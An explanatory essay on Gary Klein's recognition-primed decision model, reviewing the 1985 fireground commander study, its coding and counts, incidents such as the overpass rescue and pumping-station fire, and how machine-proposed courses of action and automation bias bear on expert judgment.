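# Recognition-Primed Decisions: How Experienced Commanders Choose, and What Changes When a Machine Offers the First Option

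## What is a recognition-primed decision?

In a recognition-primed decision, a person recognises the type of situation, which brings a workable action to mind, and then checks that action without comparing it with others. The American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco arrived at the idea in 1985, after interviewing fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in other groups, including tank platoon leaders, airline crews and design engineers.

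The work started with a fire chief who told Klein that he did not make decisions. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, published in 2025 by Klein's own training company, opens with the story. In that version, the chief warned Klein that the interview would be short because he only followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that nobody had written it down. Klein tells it a little differently in The Human Behavior Podcast's *Recognition Primed Decision Making*, where the speaker is a captain with sixteen years in the service and the conversation takes place before the actual interviews. The story is an anecdote rather than data, and retelling has probably smoothed it.

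Still, the commander's meaning is fairly clear. He made decisions all the time in the ordinary sense of the word, but he never set up two or more options and then struggled to pick the best one, as Klein (1989) explained in *Strategies of Decision Making*, an article for the US Army journal *Military Review*. *Sources of Power*, a later book by Klein, adds that the commander agreed there were options, but it was usually obvious what to do. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), the full report on the study, describes much the same response from the officers interviewed later, who were firm that no other action had crossed their minds.

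By the usual definition, the chief was right. Klein and colleagues began the study defining decision making as the selection of one option from two or more, and someone with only one option in mind isn't selecting. They kept the word "decision" but counted as a decision point any moment when more than one action was possible, whether or not the commander noticed. Sometimes the interviewers had to suggest the other action themselves, or ask what foolish thing a novice might try. This seems reasonable, since a less experienced officer at the same fire might well have acted differently. But it means that the observer, not the commander, determines what counts as a decision, and a reader who thinks deciding requires deliberation could take the same interviews as evidence about skilled habit.

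### The older account of a good choice

In the decades before Klein's study, researchers who gave advice on deciding well mostly recommended one method, the rational choice strategy. It goes like this:

1. List the options.
2. Set the criteria for judging them.
3. Give each criterion a weight according to its importance.
4. Rate every option on every criterion.
5. Multiply the ratings by the weights, add them up, and pick the option with the highest total.

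In symbols, an option with ratings r₁, r₂, … on criteria with weights w₁, w₂, … gets the score w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …. In an invented example, a staff must choose between a bridge and a ford for crossing a river, based on speed (weight 3) and concealment (weight 2). On a scale of 1 to 5, the bridge rates 5 for speed and 1 for concealment, for a score of 17. The ford rates 2 and 5, for a score of 16, so the bridge wins. With equal weights the ford would have won, so the quality of the result depends on how well someone has judged the importance of each criterion.

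This is called multiattribute utility analysis. It is a form of concurrent comparison, which means weighing several options at once on the same criteria. The fire chief's habit was closer to serial evaluation, which means examining one option at a time and stopping at the first that works.

Klein sees several strengths in the older method. Anyone who repeats the same analysis should get the same result, the procedure leaves nothing out, and novices who work through it find out what they do not know. It also produces a list of reasons, which helps when people with different concerns have to agree. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, a survey for the Army, mentions one success, the selection of a type of bullet for the Denver police, which the researchers Hammond and Adelman described in 1976. There was little time pressure, the problem did not change, and police officers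 and citizens both had a stake in the answer.

The method is hard to use when time is short because it gives no guidance until every option's total is in. It also treats the options as fixed, so if someone on the staff suggests a smoke screen to hide the bridge, the ratings change and the scoring has to start again. Klein and colleagues found only three earlier studies relevant to how time pressure affects decision making. In two of them, people trained in decision strategies did better when they had enough time, but there was no sign of a benefit when time was short. Two studies are thin evidence, though little more was available at the time.

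### The Army's planning procedure

The US Army built its formal planning on the same pattern. Its military decision-making process takes a commander and staff from a new mission to a written order. They develop several courses of action, which are plans or outlines of plans for reaching an objective, and choose between them. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process MDMP*, a commercial guide based on Army doctrine, describes seven steps in which leaders develop, analyse and compare courses of action and select the best. The chapters of the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook for junior leaders, follow the same order, starting with receipt and analysis of the mission and moving on to the development, analysis and comparison of courses of action. The commander then approves one and the staff writes the order.

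The five steps of rational choice are easy to see there. Klein pointed out in 1989 that officers who followed the 1984 edition of Field Manual 101-5, the Army's manual on staff organisation and operations, were supposed to use multiattribute utility analysis. The Army later loosened this requirement but kept the comparison step. In 1997 Klein listed among his field's results a change to the manual that encouraged recognition along with analysis.

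Officers may not have compared the options in earnest. According to Klein, subordinates usually knew which option they preferred and filled out the briefing with ones they had already rejected. A former officer, writing in ShadowBox Training's *RPD*, remembers an unwritten rule that the preferred course of action went in the middle. Once, the battalion commander picked the outlandish option instead, reasoning that it would surprise the enemy, and the unit did poorly in that day's exercise. Schmitt and Klein claimed in *A Recognitional Planning Model* that planners usually ignored formal planning models because the models were too slow. All of these witnesses favoured a rival method, so their accounts call for some caution. Still, the staged briefing is a useful comparison for machine advice, because in both cases the commander receives options from someone or something else.

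### Why the Army paid for a study of firefighters

Through the 1970s and 1980s the US Army tried to turn traditional decision research into training and software, with disappointing results. Klein wrote in *Military Review* of "unused decision aids" and ineffective training programmes. In 1985 the basic research programme of the US Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences began funding a different kind of work, including a study of how people make hard decisions under time pressure and uncertainty.

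Klein had left a research post with the Air Force in 1978 to start a small consulting firm in Yellow Springs, Ohio. According to Yellow Springs News' *Psychologist Gary Klein* (2014), the firm struggled for its first seven years, and the Army's money was the turning point. Klein says on the podcast that he imagined most other bidders would propose a laboratory task and vary the time pressure. He wanted to study people who already made decisions under time pressure. Firefighters suited him because seconds count at a fire, lives depend on the outcome, and the officers have time to talk at the station between calls. The firefighters his team interviewed averaged 23 years of experience.

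The Army saw the study partly as groundwork for the kind of military software whose designers now have to take it into account. In the foreword to the 1988 report, Edgar Johnson, the institute's technical director, placed the study within research on automated decision aids for command staffs. He argued that if researchers could draw out what experts know and record it properly, that knowledge could become the basis for future aids.

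The interviewers found signs that the officers compared options side by side at fewer than 12% of the decision points they examined. Klein's team had expected the officers to compare two options, a favourite and a contrast, and had thought even this a radical guess.

The study became one of the starting points of naturalistic decision making, a field that examines how experienced people decide in real work, under time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes. Traditional experiments tended to give novices an unfamiliar problem with clear goals and a correct answer, and to measure how far they fell short of it. Naturalistic researchers instead try to describe what experts do in their own jobs. When a task has no right answer, they treat the experts' strategies as the standard, although a description of what experts do cannot by itself show that they do it well.

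Klein is the researcher most associated with the field, and he organised its first conference, in Dayton, Ohio, in 1989, with the Army institute as sole sponsor. In his 1997 survey, he credits earlier work by Adriaan de Groot, who was studying the choices of chess grandmasters in 1935, and Jens Rasmussen, who had studied nuclear power plant operators in Denmark. The Army's programme also supported several other researchers and brought them together every year to review their work. Klein (1993) set out the recognition-primed model, the best known of its kind, in *Decision Making in Action*, the book that followed the conference. In the same volume, Raanan Lipshitz of the University of Haifa reviewed nine models of this general kind.

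### Good enough, and first

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had already questioned the idea that people search for the best option. He proposed that they instead take the first option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Fireground commanders have a reason to satisfice, because a fire grows while they think.

Klein and colleagues pointed out that Simon had not explained how a person could be sure of finding a workable option without first generating and evaluating a great many. Their answer is experience. A commander who has been to hundreds of house fires recognises the next one as typical, and a typical action comes to mind with it. If this is correct, the first option is usually a decent one and the commander loses little by stopping there, but if it is wrong, satisficing is just haste. Much of the argument over the model is about whether it is correct.

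Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening, why, and what comes next. An expectancy is what should happen next if the person has recognised the situation correctly, so if it doesn't happen, they may have misread the situation. Mental simulation is imagining an action step by step to see whether it would work in the current situation, which is how the commander checks the first option.

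### When software proposes the plan

A decision aid is software that informs a human choice by showing data, warnings or proposed actions. Examples include digital maps of enemy positions and alarms. The aids that Klein criticised in 1989 required officers to enter probabilities and ratings, so people who were good at sizing up a situation spent their time entering numbers. The aids were also brittle, meaning they failed in situations their designers had not foreseen. According to Klein, they became less helpful as problems grew more complex, when people most needed help.

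An aid that proposes courses of action uses the mission, the terrain and the positions of the forces to produce one plan or several ranked plans, which it displays for the commander to accept, change or reject. A plan displayed before the commander has formed one is the first-presented option. Such software weakens the old complaint that comparing options takes too long, because a computer may generate and score a long list of options faster than a staff can write down two, but someone still has to judge whether the plan fits the situation on the ground.

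A known hazard is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine does not flag. For example, a commander might send a column down the proposed route despite fresh reports that the bridge is out, or overlook an enemy unit because no warning came up.

In 1988, Klein and colleagues predicted that software offering options would go unused or would make performance worse under time pressure, and that software supporting situation awareness would improve it. They called this a hypothesis and had not tested any software. Their interviews could not settle it either. They sorted the decision points by strategy, and none fell into the category for commanders who received options from an outside source and selected one, so the study behind the model is about people who came up with the first option themselves.

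When experienced fire commanders recognized a situation, they knew both what to do and what to expect, so they could notice if they had misread the fire. If experts act on the first workable option, what happens when a machine supplies it? A commander might still size up the situation independently and treat the machine's plan as one more thing to test, or might go straight to checking the plan.

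## What did the fireground study do and find?

The claim that experienced commanders act on the first workable option was originally based on 26 fire officers' recollections of 32 incidents. Klein and colleagues did the study with fire departments in Ohio and Indianapolis between April and October 1985. The Army issued the report in June 1988, but an edited version by Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, with a new commentary, did not appear in a journal until 2010.

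### The officers and the incidents

The team approached ten fire departments, and seven agreed to take part, one with restrictions. Some departments let the researchers contact any officer, while others picked the officers themselves, so the sample may lean towards people whose chiefs thought well of them. The sample consisted of six lieutenants, four captains and sixteen chiefs, who had served for between 12 and 37 years, with an average of 23.

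The researchers used rank and years of service as rough measures of expertise and did not test how well these officers commanded. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, an account of the interview method that grew out of the study, conceded that neither measure tracks performance as well as one would like.

Each interview covered an incident that was unusual or had challenged the officer as a commander. The team collected accounts of 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. One huge fire at an oil pumping station counts as three incidents, and two officers of different rank described another fire separately, so the set covers slightly fewer separate events. The median fire took about two hours to contain.

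Klein's team wanted hard cases because expertise is easiest to see when a problem is unusual but experience still helps. According to Klein and MacGregor, experts find it difficult to say much about routine work because their knowledge has become automatic, and on a completely new problem they are novices like anyone else. The team also argued that commanders should deliberate more in hard incidents than in ordinary ones, so if they ever struggled to choose, it would be there. That seems right, although an officer looking for a good story might also remember a fire where the answer came immediately.

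### The interviews

The researchers tried riding along on fire calls. This gave them a feel for the work, but serious fires were too rare to justify keeping observers on standby, so the data come from interviews of about two hours each. The team taped the interviews and usually sent two interviewers, because one person struggled to keep up with the whole story.

The officer first described the incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over it and built a timeline of what happened and what the officer knew or could see at each stage. For each decision, they asked what the officer was trying to achieve, which other options came to mind, how the officer chose the option taken, and how conscious the choice had been.

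The order of the questions counts in the study's favour. Interviewers asked first about rules, calculations and the weighing of options, and looked for other explanations only when the officer couldn't describe any of these. The team also expected to find comparison, guessing that officers would weigh a favourite against one other option. In Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), Klein traced this guess to Peer Soelberg's research on how students choose jobs. Most of the students quickly settled on a favourite, then tried to show that it was at least as good as one other job in every way that mattered.

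Few of the officers described comparing options, even when the interviewers suggested alternatives. So it is hard to argue that the officers were just saying what the researchers wanted to hear, though they could have misremembered.

### How the researchers found and coded the decisions

After each interview, the team wrote an account of the incident and checked it against the tape. They then marked the decision points in the account, leaving out trivial ones. For each point they recorded the possible actions, how the officer chose, how long the choice took, how much time pressure there was and how much experience the choice required. They found between one and ten points per incident, about five on average.

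In Incident 12, a simple house fire, there was a decision point by the team's definition even though the commander had thought of only one action. He sent a crew into the building with a hose to attack the seat of the fire, the place where it was burning, which looks like standard procedure. When the interviewers pressed him, they learned that he could have sent the hose around the back and sprayed through the windows, which might even have been faster. He had never considered it. Water from the back would have driven the fire further into the house, and he complained that people who should know better did this too often to protect their crews. But it could still be the right move if the house was empty or not worth saving, so it counted as a second possible action.

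Klein and colleagues called this part of the analysis "largely inferential". They could sometimes code a point from the officer's answers, but otherwise had to rely on their knowledge of the incident and of fire department procedures.

Because coding took three to seven hours per incident, the team decided not to check formally whether two people working separately would code the same account the same way. Instead, a second interviewer criticised each analysis and the two principal investigators reread it. This would catch careless mistakes, but all of these people belonged to the same project. An outside team might have marked different decision points or sorted them differently, and the study does not show how much that would have changed the totals.

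The researchers tried several coding schemes. The main categories they ended up with were:

- **Matched to a familiar type:** the officer recognised the situation as typical and took the typical action.
- **Deliberated:** the officer consciously weighed two or more options against each other.
- **Constructed:** the problem was unfamiliar and the officer had to invent a way of dealing with it.
- **Option Selection:** the officer received the options from an outside source and selected one.

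The researchers also looked for procedural rules of the form "if x, do y" that a complete novice could safely follow, and found none. Officers did follow rules, but knowing when a rule applied took experience. For example, a novice can't use the rule "if the roof is about to collapse, get out" without being able to recognize an imminent collapse.

### The counts

The table gives the results with and without the pumping-station fire, which the researchers separated because the local officers had no experience with anything like it. The percentages are calculated from the report's counts.

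| How the officer chose | All decision points | Without the pumping station | Pumping station only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to a familiar type | 127 (81.4%) | 117 (87.3%) | 10 |
| Deliberated | 18 (11.5%) | 10 (7.5%) | 8 |
| Constructed | 11 (7.1%) | 7 (5.2%) | 4 |
| Option Selection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 156 | 134 | 22 |

Similar proportions hold beyond the 1985 interviews, according to Klein (2008). In *Naturalistic Decision Making*, he wrote that recognition-primed choices generally made up between 80% and 90% of the decisions in his group's interviews with fireground commanders.

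The 127 matches include three cases in which an officer was reminded of a particular earlier event. At an apartment fire, a commander noticed a billboard near the roof, remembered another billboard that had fallen during a fire, and had the crowd move back. The team had expected far more such cases. They attributed the low number to officers having been to so many fires that the separate memories had merged into a general type. At three other points, the officer acted because something did not match. In one, a captain pulled his crew out of a house before the floor collapsed into a basement fire he did not know about.

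When officers did deliberate, they kept it simple. One had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, and chose a hand ladder rather than the remains of the staircase because the ladder was safer. Another, worried about leaking gas in an empty house, considered breaking in but went to look for the owners or a key because he did not want the public to see firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". In the examples that Klein and colleagues describe, the officer looked for no further options and based the decision on a single consideration, such as safety or time. None of the officers did anything close to the weighted scoring that the Army's manual required of its staffs.

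The study's figures are slightly inconsistent. In their discussion, the researchers wrote that officers had more than one option in mind at 28 decision points and compared options at 16 of them. The tables list 18 deliberated choices and 11 constructed ones, 29 in all. The researchers didn't explain the difference in the report, but by either count officers compared options at fewer than 12% of decision points.

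If an alternative existed only because an interviewer suggested it, the officer had nothing to compare, so the decision point would nearly always be counted as a recognition match. The more of these points the researchers found, the higher the percentage of recognition. Officers had more than one option in mind at 28 points, and they compared options at 16 of them, or 57%. They were quite willing to compare two options when they had two, but the study found that they rarely had a second.

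The 156 decision points come from 26 people, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. An officer who tells a story as a series of obvious moves will contribute five or more matches at once.

### How fast the officers chose

The officers made 122 of the 156 choices (78%) in under a minute, by their own estimates. One table in the report has 132, but that figure makes the total come to more than 156, and the breakdown by strategy gives 122:

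| How the officer chose | Under 1 minute | 1–2 minutes | 2–5 minutes | Over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to a familiar type | 114 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Deliberated | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Constructed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 122 | 15 | 10 | 9 |

These times are rough estimates. Many officers answered "immediately", which the researchers recorded as less than a minute. The estimates also leave out the time the officer spent working out what was going on, which Klein and colleagues admitted was often the most important part of the decision. A commander who studies a building for three minutes and then instantly orders a second alarm counts as having decided in under a minute.

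All nine choices that took over five minutes came from the pumping station. Elsewhere, officers deliberated at ten points and finished in under a minute at five of them. This seems to conflict with the researchers' claim that comparing options side by side is "probably impossible" when time is short. Officers at a fire surely don't have time to score many options on many criteria, but they do have time to judge whether a ladder or a burnt staircase is safer.

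The researchers rated the time pressure themselves, mostly from the timelines. At 61% of the decision points they judged that the officer was about to lose control of the fire or that lives were in danger.

### Speed is not accuracy

Klein and colleagues studied how officers chose. They did not grade the decisions, though they noted that some were errors.

At a fire in a factory insulated with polyurethane, the commander wanted to keep his crews outside because burning polyurethane gives off very toxic smoke. It was after midnight, and he saw no cars or lights. He decided almost immediately, and with confidence, not to search for people. But someone had been inside. That person had started the fire with a space heater and escaped, and his car was still near the scene. The researchers suspected that the danger of the smoke had made the commander less alert to signs of life. No one died, and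 staying outside may have been the right decision anyway, but the coding scheme has no place to record that the commander's confident reading of the scene was partly wrong.

The study also had no group of inexperienced officers, so it can't show that experience makes people act on a single option. Novices might also settle on one option, but a worse one.

### Why no one chose from a list

The Option Selection category came from the laboratory, where an experimenter typically hands people a set of options and asks them to pick one.

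Commanders at these fires had a radio, a crew and a view of the building, but no staff or computer to draw up a list of options. The zero describes that setting and does not show that experienced commanders would ignore a list, or use it badly, if they had one.

Commanders sometimes received a single proposal from someone else. At a car crash, firefighters shouted for the hydraulic cutters, which were standard procedure, but the commander thought of another way to get the driver out and used it. At a house fire, an officer who had just handed over command received an order he believed was wrong and had to think about whether to obey. The report gives this second case as an example of deliberation. These incidents resemble a machine offering one plan more closely than an experimenter's list of options would, but the team did not categorize them separately. Two anecdotes can't establish a pattern,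 but they suggest that commanders can reject someone else's proposal and that receiving one may make them think harder.

### The pumping-station fire

At Christmas 1983, a large oil tank ruptured and caught fire at a rural pumping station, sending up flames more than 50 feet high. The wind chill was −40 degrees. The site had no water, very little foam and only a few roads. Fire companies came from six small towns, and at first no one was clearly in command. The firefighters wore masks against the cold, which made it hard to tell who the officers were.

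Commanders made some of the early decisions quickly. The acting chief of one department found oil spreading along a ditch towards a railway and a chemical plant, and had a truckload of salt and gravel brought in to block it. His crew had sealed the ditch within an hour of setting out for the fire. The researchers classified ten of the 22 decision points at the pumping station as matches to a familiar type, and the decision to block the ditch may well have been one of them.

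The harder problem was tank 91, which held 96,000 barrels of oil and was burning around the rim. If it burst as well, the fire could spread through the rest of the complex. The officers discussed several ways of getting foam onto it:

- They could drive the ladder truck right up to the tank, but the ground was rough and they might lose a $400,000 vehicle if the oil boiled over.
- They could send firefighters up the tank's own ladder. This had worked at earlier rim fires, but anyone on the ladder would probably die if the tank burst.
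- They could spray from the highway, which was safer but further away.

They chose the highway, and the wind broke up the foam before it could cover the fire. The older theory describes this kind of decision.

More meetings followed, some with about 50 people drifting in and out. Machine shops made steel pipes that could hook over the side of the tank, but the foam burned off in the heat. Specialists from an oil company climbed the tank despite the chiefs' warnings, but they also failed, hampered by a frozen truck and what seemed to be a faulty pump. One commander said of this period that "our heads were like stone". Eventually the pipeline company called in two men from another firm. The chiefs said these men sized up the fire and knew precisely what to do and where to find the equipment. Even with their help, the fire took seven days to contain.

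Klein and colleagues concluded that the chiefs had become novices again. The fire matched no type they knew, so they had to list options and reason about them, while people who knew such fires could see at once what was needed. The oil-company team's failure is a reminder that a specialist's title doesn't guarantee the right experience. The explanation is persuasive, but the researchers interviewed only two of the local officers, so the description of how the successful consultants thought is second-hand.

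The fire differed from the others in ways besides familiarity. The officers had hours or days for some of their choices, and the researchers judged time pressure to be high at only three of the 22 decision points. Several departments had to agree on a plan, which forces people to say their options aloud. The researchers acknowledged that the deliberation might belong to the group more than to any individual. The case therefore can't show whether the officers compared options because they lacked experience, had time, or were in a meeting.

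The numbers for this fire are also inconsistent. The researchers wrote that roughly 59% of the decisions involved conscious deliberation, but their table lists 8 out of 22, or 36%. Adding the four constructed choices raises the share to only 55%.

### What the officers could remember

The study depends on officers' reports of their own thinking. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson had argued in 1977 that people often have little insight into their mental processes and describe them inaccurately. Klein's team replied that inaccurate reports are common but not inevitable. They tried to reduce the problem by asking officers what they saw, heard and thought at a particular moment, rather than simply asking why.

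The age of some incidents makes this harder. Nineteen had happened within the previous year, but four were more than five years old. The basement fire had happened ten years earlier, and one officer described an explosion from over 25 years before. The researchers found that officers remembered such events vividly, but an officer who considered an alternative for two seconds and dropped it could easily have forgotten it by the time of the interview, which would make the decision look like pure recognition.

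Klein and colleagues wrote in 1988 that "we do not present our data as firm evidence supporting our model". They regarded the interviews as a source of hypotheses and listed questions about the model that still needed research, including whether officers store familiar types of situation and whether they evaluate one option at a time.

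## How does an expert get from a scene to an action without comparing options?

In the model that Klein's team drew from the interviews, an expert recognizes a situation, which brings an action to mind, and then checks that action by mentally simulating it. In Klein's wording, recognition only primes the decision, because the expert may still change or reject the action after simulating it.

### What recognition brings to mind

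When an expert recognises a situation, four things come to mind together: the cues to watch, an expectation of what will happen next, realistic goals, and a typical action. Klein illustrates them with a fire in the laundry chute of a four-storey apartment building. The captain saw no smoke from the street, went down to the basement and found flames running up the chute. He judged it to be a vertical-shaft fire that had only just started. His goal was therefore to put it out before it spread, and the cue to watch was how far up it had climbed. He expected his crews to get above it in time, so he took the typical action for such a fire and sent hoses to the floors above.

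The captain was wrong about how far the fire had spread. The crews reported that it had already passed them, and when he returned to the front of the building he realised it had reached the fourth floor. With this new reading of the scene, his goal became getting people out, and the front stairway, which he had had no reason to think about before, became the main escape route. He thought the fire might spread faster than people could get out, so he ordered a search and called for more crews, and about twenty people escaped.

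The captain's first order made sense for the fire he thought he was facing. According to Klein and colleagues' account of his interview, he had assumed that the caller rang soon after the fire began, and his first look at the building was incomplete. But taking a longer look can also cause delay. At a restaurant fire in the same study, an officer went down to the lower basement without a hose crew to find the fire, then had to run back up several flights of stairs to fetch them. In most incidents, the researchers found three to five moments when new information changed the officer's goals. If the model is right, most of the difficulty lies in reading the scene, which the study's timings did not include.

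### The steps in order

In words, the fullest diagram in Klein's 1993 chapter goes like this:

1. The commander judges whether the situation is familiar. If it isn't, they look for more information and size it up again.
2. If it is familiar, the cues, expectancies, goals and possible actions come to mind, with the most typical action first.
3. If events go against the expectancies, the commander goes back to sizing up the situation.
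4. Otherwise, the commander imagines carrying out the first action. If it would work, they do it. If it would nearly work, they change it and imagine it again. If it can't be fixed, they move on to the next most typical action.

Few decisions need all of this, and in his 1997 survey Klein distinguished three versions. In the simplest, which he thinks is probably the most common, the commander recognises the situation and immediately carries out the typical action. The officer did this when he sent a hose crew into a burning house without thinking of the back windows. He didn't deliberately check his reading of the fire, so if it had been wrong, his order would have been based on the mistake.

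In the second version, the commander isn't sure what is going on, either from the start or because something unexpected happens, and has to diagnose the situation before choosing an action. One way is to build a story that accounts for the evidence. If there are two possible explanations, the commander may build a story for each and compare their plausibility. The claim that experts examine one option at a time is about actions, and Klein allows for comparing explanations of a scene.

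In the third version, the situation is clear but the action might not suit it, so the commander tests the action by imagining it carried out. In Klein's example, staff at a forest fire were considering a key road for moving crews to and from the fire line. One of them pointed out that a slight change of wind could bring the fire across it. They closed the road and used a less convenient one, without comparing the strengths and weaknesses of the two.

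### A fire that did not behave as expected

The captain who pulled his crew out of a house before the floor fell in went through something like the second version, though he never reached a diagnosis. His crew, on the first floor, sprayed the flames they found beyond the living room, but the flames kept coming back and the room stayed very hot and oddly quiet. He noticed the heat and the quiet because he usually left the ear flaps of his mask open. "The quietness got me," he said. He ordered his crew out without knowing that the main fire was in the basement beneath them, where their water could not reach it.

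As the crew left, they thought a man was missing. The captain had sent the man outside earlier for a break but stayed behind for him anyway, and had to jump out of a window when the floor of the next room gave way.

He put his decision down to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues explained it more plainly: heat, noise and the effect of water normally fit a familiar pattern at a fire, and here they did not. Another commander, at a plastics factory, had a more exact expectancy. If his hoses had been hitting the seat of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside.

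Unlike the factory commander, the captain in the house didn't know what his failed expectancy meant. He didn't quite follow the diagram either, because he gave the order to leave before gathering information and sizing up the scene again. Perhaps "a fire I don't understand" is a familiar type for an experienced firefighter, and getting out is the typical action. That would fit the case into the model, but it also shows how easy it is to stretch the model to cover a case afterwards.

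### Four options in under a minute

The overpass rescue is the report's clearest example of serial evaluation. A semi-conscious woman lay face down across the metal supports of a sign above a highway. Two members of the rescue squad had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs. The lieutenant in charge had to secure her before she slid off, and he thought of four ways to do it:

1. **Kingsley harness.** This was the standard equipment, but it fastened from the front. Turning the woman over would have endangered her and the crew, and he thought that fastening it from behind would strain her back. Tests the next day showed he was right.
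2. **Howd strap.** This was also standard, but it had the same problem as the harness.
3. **Howd strap, used differently.** He couldn't think of a method simple enough to talk his crew through.
4. **Ladder belt.** Firefighters wear this to clip themselves to a ladder. It could go on from behind and had only one buckle.

The lieutenant ordered the belt. According to Klein and colleagues, he decided less than a minute after arriving and never compared two options. They suggested that a familiar type of situation comes with an "action queue", a standard response followed by a standard backup. The lieutenant had used up the queue after the second option and had to invent the other two.

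The belt then failed because it was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman, who was slender and completely limp, slid through it. She fell into the arms of a ladder crew working from the highway below, where the lieutenant had sent their truck. The researchers judged that tying a rope around her wrists was the only workable choice. The lieutenant thought of this only afterwards, because rescuers no longer regarded rope as a main tool.

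In his mental simulation, the lieutenant found real faults in the harness and the strap but missed the size of the belt. He seems to have imagined putting it on her but not what would happen once it took her weight. Klein writes that experts take the first option that works, but in practice this means the first one that works in their imagination. Comparing the options side by side would not obviously have helped the lieutenant, since he had not thought of the rope, but asking himself for one more option might have.

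### Lifting a driver out through the roof

At one car crash, imagining the action led an acting lieutenant away from standard procedure, even as firefighters shouted for the standard hydraulic tool. The lieutenant had found the driver unconscious in a car that seemed to have rolled over. The doors had jammed and the roof had almost come off its posts.

The lieutenant hesitated. He had heard of firefighters lifting a victim out through the top of a car but had never done it. He pushed the loose roof aside, looked down at the driver and imagined the lift, including the angle, how to turn the man and where to put a board to support his back. The lift seemed to work. He imagined it at least once more, and when it still worked, he gave the order.

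His crew did use the hydraulic tool, but with a new cutting attachment to take off the roof. The lieutenant had not foreseen that the driver's legs would be stuck under the dashboard, and other firefighters had to free his knees. They had the man out about four minutes after the plan was complete.

In their discussion, Klein and colleagues wrote that the lieutenant spent a few seconds imagining the lift, but in their account of the incident, about five minutes passed between his arrival and the finished plan. Both could be right, because the five minutes include trying the doors and looking over the car. It is also less clear here that he had only one option in mind, since he must have set the standard one aside somehow, even if he never compared the two.

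### Other ways to avoid a full comparison

Decision researchers already had theories of how people choose without scoring every option on every criterion. One is elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1972. A person collects several options, drops those that fall short on one criterion, then moves to the next criterion until one option is left. Using this method, the lieutenant on the overpass would have considered the harness, strap and belt together, dropped the two that had to go on from the front, and chosen the belt.

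Klein and colleagues objected to this description of their officers on several grounds. Collecting the options first takes time, and a new idea halfway through means starting again. The last option left might also be unacceptable on a criterion that nobody has checked yet. The belt, for example, would have been the last option left before anyone asked whether it fitted, although the lieutenant's own method did not reveal the poor fit either.

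In another theory, a person considers one option at a time and rejects it if it falls below a fixed minimum on any criterion. Klein and colleagues thought this theory came closer to what they had found, but it does not explain why the first option is a good one. They also saw no sign that officers went through a list of criteria. An officer matched the whole situation to a familiar type and examined the action closely only if something about the match seemed doubtful.

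That last difference is hard to establish from interviews. The lieutenant rejected options because they would endanger people, hurt the woman's back or confuse the crew, and these could easily be minimum standards he applied without listing. The more important difference is where the options come from, which these theories, like Simon's, leave unexplained.

### How much time does this save?

Suppose a commander checks options one at a time until one works, and each option has the same chance p of working, regardless of what happened to the earlier ones. The commander always makes one check, and with probability 1 − p the option fails and the search starts again. The average number of checks, N, is therefore 1 + (1 − p)N, so N = 1/p.

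If each option has a 0.8 chance of passing the commander's check, the commander examines 1.25 options on average to find one that works. At 20 seconds per check, that takes 25 seconds. Scoring three options on five criteria requires fifteen ratings, which take 150 seconds at 10 seconds each.

| Chance that an option works | Average options examined | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 25 seconds |
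| 0.5 | 2 | 40 seconds |
| 0.2 | 5 | 100 seconds |
| 0.1 | 10 | 200 seconds |

Serial evaluation is faster on average when p is above about 0.13. But with p at 0.2, about one search in five still needs more than seven checks and takes longer than scoring would have. The 20 seconds per check is plausible, since the lieutenant on the overpass evaluated four options in less than 15 seconds each.

The calculation favors serial evaluation in two ways. First, it assumes that one option's failure doesn't affect the next one's chances. But the strap failed for the same reason as the harness, and when a typical action fails, the situation may not be typical. If the first option works with probability 0.8 and each later one with only 0.3, the average rises to about 1.7 options, or 33 seconds, which is still quick. Second, the calculation assumes that any option that passes the check will work, but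 the ladder belt passed and then failed.

It also makes comparison look slower than it has to be, because full scoring is about the slowest way to compare. Choosing between the ladder and the burnt stairs needs only two ratings, which would take 20 seconds at the same rate, no longer than a single check. So most of the time saved comes from not scoring everything. Serial evaluation has another advantage that the averages leave out. Klein points out that the commander always has an action ready, so if the roof starts to give way after ten seconds, they can carry out the option they are considering.

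The saving depends mostly on p, and therefore on the quality of the first option, which Klein's group later tested with chess players.

### Questioning the first reading

In the fireground model, a commander starts to doubt a reading mainly when the situation is unfamiliar or an expectancy fails. Marvin Cohen and his colleagues thought that experts also actively look for problems with their readings. *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Wolf, 1996) presents a recognition/metacognition model of how people handle uncertainty and novelty while still using their experience. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. In this model, the expert first recognises the situation and then, if there is time, criticises that reading and tries to repair it.

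Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, turned the model into training for naval officers. They drew on interviews about nine incidents in which officers had to decide whether to engage an aircraft or vessel whose intentions were unknown. An officer's reading of such a contact can have three kinds of fault:

- **It is incomplete.** The contact moves like a military aircraft, but that says nothing about whether it means to attack.
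- **The evidence conflicts.** The aircraft is heading for the ship, which suggests an attack, but slowly, which suggests a routine patrol.
- **It rests on an unreliable assumption.** A turn towards the ship looks hostile, but only if the aircraft is close enough to have detected the ship.

The officer can respond by collecting more information, considering something else they know, or changing an assumption to see what follows. Fixing one fault may expose another, as when an assumption that fills a gap in the story conflicts with something the officer has already seen.

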